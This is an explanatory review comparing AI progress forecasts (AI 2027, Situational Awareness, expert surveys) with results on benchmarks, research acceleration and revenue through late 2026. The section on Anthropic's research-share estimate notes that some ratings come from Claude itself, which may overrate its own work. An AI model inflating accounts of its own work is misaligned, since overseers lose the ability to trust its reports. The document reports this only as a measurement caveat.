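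Some of the overreaction came from a difference between two measurements of the same model. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but Epoch AI's figures decided the question, and the highest score it measured for o3 was 18.7%. People also struggled to judge which problems would be hard for AI. The Epoch AI writer who reviewed the survey had expected a score clearly above 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level. But AI didn't master those levels in order. It could sometimes guess the answer to a harder problem from an informal argument, without the proof a mathematician would want.

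### Short and long timelines

People who expected HLMI by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher being better. The early group averaged −0.01 and the later group 0.06. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

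This makes the survey a poor test of anyone's date for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project observed that the respondents had a median date of 2030 for HLMI and got the benchmarks about right, which "naively" suggests that AI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would support the later dates, since the people who gave them did equally well. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still put HLMI decades away, if they think the tests leave out most of what makes a job difficult. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, as someone with this view. RE-Bench, for instance, gives the AI one well-defined problem at a time with quick feedback, while a researcher at an AI company may work with millions of lines of code and several projects at once.

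Some of the people behind *AI 2027* also entered the survey. Of 413 entrants, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, though Kokotajlo was 8th among those who answered before o3. All three did especially well on Cybench, where most respondents' forecasts were too low. Vollmer's worst benchmark forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, and all three of these forecasts were too high. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, kept his rank private because he was responsible for deciding the results.

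### AI 2027 and Cotra's review

*AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and by more. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, according to the AI Futures Project. That was a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, for a pace multiplier of about 0.2. At the end of the year, the record was still four points below the mid-year prediction.

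The forecast failed within a few months, and it concerned coding, which the scenario relies on to speed up AI research. But the miss is weak evidence against the rest of the scenario, because SWE-bench Verified consists of small, separate repairs, and the best models were already solving most of them. The scenario's forecast for Cybench was closer, at 85% for late 2025 compared with a best score of 82%. The scenario also forecast 65% on OSWorld for mid-2025, a level that AI had passed by the end of the year. Its main coding prediction was about time horizons, which don't have a maximum score.

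Cotra entered her forecasts on December 13, 2024, a week before o3 was announced. In a later review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she too had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 made the basis of her forecast outdated within days. She had also greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. People usually accuse forecasters of the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical value, and she thought she had made that mistake herself in earlier years. She still came third in the survey.

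### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also included four questions about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models. Under a framework from 2023, the company rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before accounting for safeguards. Respondents estimated the chance that a model would reach a higher rating by the end of 2025.

| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
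|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median respondent put the probability above 50% for both cybersecurity and autonomy, and both questions soon resolved yes. OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, reached medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model reached medium for autonomy, both before the company replaced the framework in April 2025. But those probabilities were cautious, and the median for chemical and biological threats was only 30%, though that question also resolved yes. Over the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

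Under the old framework, a model could reach a high rating for chemical and biological threats by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a threat at all. Many respondents argued that AI was unlikely to invent a novel weapon, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they paid too little attention to the second criterion, which GPT-5.2 appears to have met. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a high rating, but this can't be the main reason for the forecasting error, since it would have applied equally to cybersecurity and autonomy.

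It was unclear how to grade this question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unanswered because the new framework defined biological and chemical risk differently. They had also noted that OpenAI, in its report on Deep Research, wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to reach that point soon. The final "yes" treats the new high rating as equivalent to the old one, which is reasonable, but all of these questions measure a company's judgment about its models as well as what the models can do.

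### Expert forecasts for competitive programming

LEAP's experts greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder coding test made up of problems from programming contests. Almost every model failed its hard section in 2025. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted a best score on that section of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

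A reader of that report objected that the test set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. Those four had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number solved by at least one AI. The objection is a fair warning about small tests, since each problem here is worth almost 7 percentage points, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more only about 5% of the time.

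The experts disagreed with one another, as did the superforecasters, a quarter of whom expected at least 60% by 2030. The LEAP panel's miss shows that experts were still underestimating AI test scores at the end of 2025, even when forecasting a year ahead and with far better models to judge from than the XPT's participants had in 2022. It doesn't prove that AI Digest's respondents would have beaten the panel, because they never forecast this test.

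### The 2026 round

The second AI Digest survey closed on January 25, 2026. Its organizers chose harder tests, partly because AI was close to the maximum score on the old ones. In May, traders on Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave an 82% chance that AI would score at least 95% on SWE-bench Verified in 2026.

The new questions covered FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of even harder problems Epoch AI added in 2025, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. Another was about OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which OpenAI built from research and engineering problems that had delayed its own staff. Manifold ran markets on the same questions, and their prices give a median forecast for each.

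| Test | Best score, December 2025 | Date of market prices | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 18.8% | February and May 2026 | 60–70% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | April 2026 | 170–175 |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | – | May 2026 | 30–40% |

The forecast for FrontierMath, the hardest mathematics benchmark in the survey, was soon out of date. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a 13% chance in February of a score of 80% or more by the end of the year, and only a 16% chance in May. In June, the same outcome stood at 98.9% on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, which makes sense only if traders believed AI had already reached that score. If it had, AI gained at least 61 points in six months, more than two and a half times the pace of the markets' forecast of about 46 points in twelve months.

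In January, Cotra also predicted that AI would score about 80% on the easier FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, up from 40.7%. In June, Manifold traders put the chance of reaching 80% at 99%. Cotra forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by continuing to grow at its recent rate of 15.5 points a year. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected a slightly higher score. By Cotra's conversion, an index of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the easier FrontierMath problems, so AI may have come close to her year-end index forecast by the middle of the year.

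The OpenAI test is harder to forecast. On Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, traders gave a 15% chance to a score below 20% and an 18% chance to one of 60% or more. Only OpenAI can run the test, and if it publishes no results for 2026, the question will close without an answer. Lifland again has the final say on the survey's results, under rules that forbid unfair repeated attempts and require the AI to cost no more than paying people for the same work.

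Cotra also forecast whether AI would do ten practical tasks in 2026, and gave each of the five easier ones an 80% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment in mid-August. AI had clearly done two of the five, playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, where several systems earned perfect scores. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph description. Making a coherent four-minute video seemed close, and she was unsure whether an AI could organize a child's birthday party from start to finish.

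She had put a 20% chance on each of five harder tasks, and AI had arguably done one of them by producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, though some readers doubted that it could write the paper well enough. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding. She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, whereas the year before she had been too optimistic about benchmarks. She relied heavily on two AI models to help grade her predictions, and she warned that tasks she could specify easily were also likely to be easier for AI.

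## Agents that do professional work

Most of these forecasters care about benchmarks as early signs of AI that can do people's jobs. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both predicted when such AI would arrive, but most of their dates were still in the future in December 2026. Job performance is also harder to grade than test answers. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies studying their own staff and from forecasters grading their own predictions.

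### Aschenbrenner's dates

*Situational Awareness* makes four claims, each with a date, about the work AI will be able to do. A newsletter writer read the essay with friends and then assessed it in *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), which quotes or paraphrases all four claims.

| Claim | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025/26 | True of exams and many well-defined computer tasks |
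| AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | True in mathematics |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | Not due; AI does part of the work |
| Agents that work like remote colleagues start to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely | 2027/28 | Not due; further along in software than elsewhere |

The reviewer wrote in autumn 2025 that AI had "absolutely" outpaced graduates at homework and exams, but that Aschenbrenner meant more than schoolwork. At the time, agents given jobs on the open internet mostly failed. A year later the case for Aschenbrenner's claim was stronger, because AI companies' agents were finishing research tasks that most graduates couldn't attempt. The claim was also easy to satisfy, since "many college graduates" could mean almost any number. AI has exceeded his prediction that it would solve problems better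 than people with doctorates, by solving two problems that no mathematician had been able to solve.

Aschenbrenner's dates for agents were more cautious than those of some company leaders. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport argues that nothing like this happened outside programming. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Newport thinks nobody knows how to build the digital employees that companies had promised, and he quotes Gary Marcus in support. But Newport was judging only 2025, and Aschenbrenner had given agents until 2027 or 2028.

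*AI 2027* described 2025 more accurately than Altman did. It predicted that agents for everyday computer use would bungle tasks and struggle to attract users, while coding agents would start to change how programmers worked. The AI Futures Project judged both predictions broadly correct and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it expected.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI researchers has a year left to come true. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's window ends. He could therefore miss and still be nearly right. But a company's target is not a neutral forecast, and OpenAI may define the role more narrowly than he does.

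The reviewer also asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if AI made the jump he expected, but entirely through unhobbling. That outcome would vindicate his forecast of agents, because he predicted that unhobbling would turn chatbots into colleagues. It would provide much less support for his method, which leaves unhobbling out of the sum.

### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded progress at 65% of the predicted pace. This headline figure is one of several averages the group could have chosen.

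| Method of averaging | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| By category of prediction | 58–66% |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% |
| Median of single predictions | 84% |

The averages differ because compute, where the scenario was mostly on schedule, accounts for seven of the 15 individual predictions but only one of the categories. If those seven had an average pace of 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for all 15 to average 0.75. The median is highest because a few very low scores barely affect it.

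The group converted the grade into dates by assuming that the whole scenario would unfold at 0.65 times its predicted pace. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027, about 20 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by 0.65 gives 31 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group thought even these dates were too early, because it expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. The method also assumes that an average over revenue, chips and test scores applies to AI's takeover of AI research, which hasn't started.

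In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as its working figure. AI progress probably sped up between the two gradings, but the group also changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and some older compute predictions. It also began to score AI's effect on research separately for public models and for models that companies use internally. The mean of the individual predictions had already been 75% in February, so the rise from 65% to 75% is not a reliable measure of acceleration.

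The group judged the story itself mostly favorably, but found some clear misses. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the group put the real lead at zero to two months. In August it thought the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the group saw no sign of that.

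### Time horizons

The scenario's main prediction about coding was that AI would handle increasingly long tasks. The group published a graph of the 80% time horizon but drew one curve incorrectly. By February 2026, METR's measurements were rising at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve and 0.66 times the pace of the published one.

The higher figure is the better test of the group's model because it uses what the model actually produced for a superhuman coder in March 2027, while the lower one is a fairer test of what readers saw. The group reported both and said a newer version of its model would have given a result in between.

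The intended curve also gets steeper with time, so its early part was easier to match. It reaches about three weeks of work, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May 2026, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to selected organizations. Reaching 120 hours on schedule would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one every six or seven weeks. The horizon had grown from 15 minutes in March 2025, which implies a doubling every three and a half to four months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. That is faster than Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of 4.5 months, but far too slow to stay on the scenario's curve.

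The AI Futures Project's newer model adds to the doubt about what a time horizon means. In that model, if AI progresses as fast as in *AI 2027*, the horizon reaches about a year of work at the end of 2026, about 17 times as long as in the original model. By August the group preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers. It no longer knew which horizon, if any, would show that AI could replace a company's engineers.

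LEAP's panel made a more modest forecast that was out of date almost immediately. The panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
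|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

METR published the Mythos Preview result on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The result was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. A small improvement over the next seven months would be enough to beat all three, and several stronger models came out in that time. If the horizon kept doubling every three and a half to four months, it passed 8 hours in the autumn of 2026 and will end the year at about 12 to 14 hours. The experts' forecast for reaching 8 hours would then be about four years too late, and the superforecasters' about two.

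That estimate is an extrapolation, and direct measurement has become difficult. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, measured at METR's usual standard of 50% success. METR said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Few of its existing tasks were long enough to make the best models fail.

### METR's trial and the forecast of faster research

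*AI 2027* depends more on AI speeding up AI research than on any benchmark. If better models help researchers build the next models sooner, progress accelerates and the scenario's 2027 becomes possible. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This was the group's weakest area in February, when progress was at only 17% of the scenario's pace.

A trial by METR was one reason for the low score. METR recruited open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use the AI coding tools of early 2025. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The developers took longer on the tasks where they could use AI, and the AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

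The trial's random assignment makes it stronger evidence than any survey, but it tested old tools in one setting. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented newer data that pointed to a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find programmers who will agree to work without them.

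AI company staff report much larger gains. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff around the start of 2026, the median respondent said AI doubled their coding speed. By April, the average answer was that AI quadrupled it. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

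Even an accurate figure for coding would overstate the effect on research. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest planning and waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles coding speed, the same work takes 80% of the time, which makes the researcher 1.25 times as fast overall. The AI Futures Project also says that doubling coding speed would speed up AI research by much less than a factor of two, because computing power still limits how fast experiments can run.

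### The case against the self-grading

Critics of the grading say that it obscures the most important result. They argue that the forecast depends on research speeding up, so the 17% on that measure should count for more than good scores on data centers and tests. In their view, the 65% average describes how well the group predicted the background conditions for its story.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed that it was fair to raise the speed-up, but said people were misreading the 17%. As a made-up example, suppose the scenario predicted that the research speed-up would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 over some period, and the group later estimates that it actually started at 1.03 and has reached 1.25. The gain is 17% of the predicted 0.30 if measured from the original start (0.05), but 73% if measured from the revised one (0.22). Kokotajlo said that the real estimates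 had a similar pattern, with the whole line lower than expected but the slope about right.

This reply explains the score, but a lower starting point still counts against the forecast. If the speed-up started lower and rises at the predicted rate, it will reach any given level later than the scenario says. The group accepts this, and said in August that the revised baseline reflects a real way in which the world is behind schedule. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the group's own guesses determine both the forecast and the result. One reader of the February grading suspected that the group was now underestimating the speed-up and asked for better data.

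Other objections concern what the group counted as a prediction. It gave itself credit for a passage about companies training models to follow a written specification, while admitting that companies already did this when the scenario came out. Another reader gave the group only a B or B− for predicting that companies would update their models "frequently", because the group never specified how often. Judgments like these affect the claim that most of the story is on track more than they affect the 65%, which covers only predictions with numbers.

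The most serious objection is that the scenario describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden break. Someone who expects AI to change the economy slowly could accept most of its predictions for 2025 and still reject those for 2027. Lifland thinks the two views can be told apart sooner. He expects some evidence for one or the other before AI reaches human level, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation. He and Kokotajlo also pointed to AI companies' revenue, which had risen above the scenario's path by spring 2026, as a sign of practical value that test scores can't provide.

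The group often passed up chances to make its results look better. It led with 65% when it could have led with 75% or 84%, and it didn't score research from the revised baseline. It published its calculations in a spreadsheet, so anyone who prefers other weights can apply them. But outsiders who want to grade *AI 2027* independently would still need their own estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and until late 2026 there was little evidence to base one on.

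### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The best outside evidence on research speed came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

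To estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

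The 1.9 matches the scenario's figure for the end of 2026, but it covers all progress in test scores, including the part that comes from bigger training runs, while the scenario's figure covers only software research. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. If half of the earlier progress came from growth in compute, as in Aschenbrenner's count, and that half kept its old speed, the software half must have become about 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7.

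| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration due to AI | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.72 |
| Software speed-up, *u*, that would produce it | 0.5 + 0.5*u* = 1.72 | *u* = 2.44 |

By this rough calculation, the forecast that looked worst in February was on schedule or ahead of it by autumn. But the inputs are weak. The same calculation gives 1.8 with the low end of METR's confidence interval, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The 80% figure is a guess. Better scores on well-defined tasks may also overstate how much AI has improved at everything else.

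Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which would show how much of the acceleration came from software. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. Its public report in August said AI was speeding up the work "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the real figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's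 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated the share of tasks assigned by researchers that its agents completed without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
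|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. Success also depended heavily on the type of work: agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

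These results are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's real work. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview, an older model from a different company, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which researchers' requests often lack. Anyone who read METR's horizon as the length of job that an agent could take over at a company would have overestimated that length by a factor of five or more.

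OpenAI's researchers nonetheless use agents heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, eleven times as much as before. These figures measure activity, not useful output, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgment. When OpenAI asked them about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights about training.

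Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a person. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, which may overrate its own work.

The two companies' percentages measure different things. OpenAI counts successes among tasks its staff chose to delegate, so its figure could rise while people kept all the important work. Anthropic's figure covers research and development as a whole, so it is closer to Aschenbrenner's claim about AI doing a researcher's job. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but the remaining three-quarters may be harder. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions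 to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon could.

This evidence makes Aschenbrenner's 2027 claim look possible but not yet likely to come fully true. He was much closer to right than anyone who thought the idea absurd in 2024. His date could hold if "the work of an AI researcher" means the tasks that fill most of a researcher's hours, but the evidence from late 2026 points to a later date if it means replacing the person who decides which experiments are worth running.

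### The researchers' practical tasks

Grace and colleagues report that ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave AI at least even odds of doing each of three pieces of professional work by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, independently downloading a language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose), and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new work. The respondents thought machine learning research would take much longer.

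| Task | Even odds by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Build a payment site | 2028 | Very probably feasible |
| Write a convincing pop song | 2028 | Unsettled without a blind listening test |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | About 2035 | Probably feasible, depending on the conditions |
| Research and write such a paper | About 2042 | Close, but not clearly achieved |

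Fine-tuning is routine and well documented, and by late 2026 agents were completing harder work at AI companies. The payment site is a larger project in which mistakes cost money. But ESPAI respondents were predicting only when each task would be feasible, and leading labs already had agents that could work on code for many hours. If both tasks became feasible in 2025 or 2026, the predicted dates were two or three years too late, a small error compared with those in the respondents' forecasts about mathematics.

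The question asks for a song indistinguishable from new music by a star such as Taylor Swift, so a pleasant AI song that many people stream would not qualify. Progress in coding provides no evidence about when AI will produce such a song, and the 2028 date could still be about right.

The survey's forecast of 2035 for replicating research was probably many years too late. According to Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached its maximum score. How well this matches the survey's task depends on whether the AI is given the original code, since rerunning code is much easier than rebuilding a study from the written paper alone. Even so, the forecast allowed for much slower progress.

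Writing a good machine learning paper is the one professional task here that AI hadn't clearly mastered. An agent would have to choose a worthwhile question, run experiments and judge whether the results mean anything, and OpenAI's researchers still found agents weak at choosing and judging. AI proved publishable mathematical theorems first, though the respondents had expected the paper about three years before the theorems. A computer can check a proof, but an agent has no comparable way to check whether an experiment was worth doing.

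## Revenue and public concern

Revenue is another sign of whether AI does useful work, since customers decide how much to pay for it. Most of the forecasts are about annualized revenue, or run rate, which is a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $1 billion of services in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it sold only $6 billion over the whole year.

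### Aschenbrenner's $100 billion

Situational Awareness starts from reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate was $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling in six months. Aschenbrenner extended this trend to about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. In what he called a very naive extrapolation, he projected that "a big tech company" would reach $100 billion in mid-2026 from AI products and from selling access to its models.

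He gave Google, Microsoft and Meta as examples, so he meant a single company much larger than OpenAI. To show that the figure was plausible, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year.

In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?*, an evaluation that relied on Claude for most of its analysis, called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss" because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially before April. By August, whether he had missed depended on whose revenue was counted. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives figures for three of the four possible readings of his forecast.

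| Who reaches $100 billion | Run rate in mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One big technology company | Depends on which sales count as AI | Unsettled |
| One AI developer | $65 billion (Anthropic, end of July) | Missed by about a third |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $105 billion (August) | About on time |
| The whole generative AI industry | About $175 billion (June) | Beaten easily |

The first reading is closest to what Aschenbrenner wrote and the hardest to grade. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in January 2025 that the company's AI business had a run rate of $13 billion, so Microsoft passed the $10 billion mark on time. But a company like Microsoft has to decide how much of its cloud and software income to count as AI revenue, and two companies can count the same sale. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and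 Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

Aschenbrenner's doubling rate was more accurate than his date. The table compares the leading AI developer's revenue run rate with a trend that starts at $2 billion at the end of February 2024 and doubles every six months.

| Date | Trend | Leading AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $5.5 billion (OpenAI) |
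| End of 2025 | $25 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| End of July 2026 | $57 billion | $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | $81 billion (Anthropic) |

This trend doesn't reach $100 billion until December 2026. Aschenbrenner got an earlier date partly by assuming $10 billion in early 2025, slightly ahead of the trend. Growing tenfold from there takes 20 months at his rate, which leads to autumn 2026 rather than the middle of the year. His imprecise arithmetic accounts for much of the forecast's error.

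The exact match in October is partly luck. The lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, and OpenAI's revenue doubled about every 6.7 months. Anthropic's growth also seems to have slowed. From the end of July to the end of October, its run rate grew fast enough to double in about nine months. At that pace, it would pass $100 billion around the end of January 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, points out that the company reported a surge in a single month in its filing but also warned there that growth may slow sharply.

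The revenue also came from a different source than Aschenbrenner imagined. You and Bye suggest that sales jumped because coding agents reached a critical level of ability in late 2025. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from large buyers, and its top five customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

### Two ways to count a sale

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, and the resulting gap is larger than some of the forecasting errors. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales.

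In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion. That figure was an estimate using Anthropic's method, meant to help investors compare the two companies. OpenAI's own method gave about $50 billion. Adding Anthropic's October figure gives a total of $131 billion or $151 billion, depending on which OpenAI figure is used.

Run rates are also less reliable than audited sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year, using internal data that no outside party has verified. Its actual revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Part of the $13 billion gap is due to growth, since the quarter's sales include its slower early weeks.

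### Why the AI Digest survey was too low

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found this underestimate the most striking result of the survey, because the respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

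One possible cause is that respondents forecast total sales for the year instead of the run rate. The three companies' total revenue in 2025 was close to $17 billion, so $16 billion would have been an accurate forecast of total sales. But the survey gave respondents a run rate as a starting value, and anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth factor would have produced another run rate. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine referred to annualized revenue, only two clearly meant the full year, and the other 22 didn't make clear which they meant.

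The survey's low starting value was a bigger problem. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the value respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion.

Respondents also expected revenue to grow more slowly than it did. Many wrote that they were extending a trend of two- to threefold growth a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Measured in ratios, the old starting value explains about half of the error and the underestimated growth rate the other half.

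Cotra's forecast of about $17 billion went wrong in a similar way. She recounts on Planned Obsolescence that she first blamed her misreading of the question, which she had thought was about total revenue for the year. She then realized that she must have multiplied the survey's starting value by a growth factor, so the misreading had probably made no difference. With the correct starting value, the same growth factor would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

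For December 2026, her median forecast for the same three companies was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The median was 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, though she described it as roughly a fivefold increase. OpenAI and Anthropic had almost reached it by August. Her range included the likely result, but her median was too low for a second year.

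### AI 2027 on revenue and valuations

*AI 2027* was more accurate about 2025. It predicted a run rate of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project. Its forecast for one company was higher than the median survey respondent's forecast for three combined. However, it was published in April 2025, about three months after the survey closed, which gave it the advantage of newer revenue figures.

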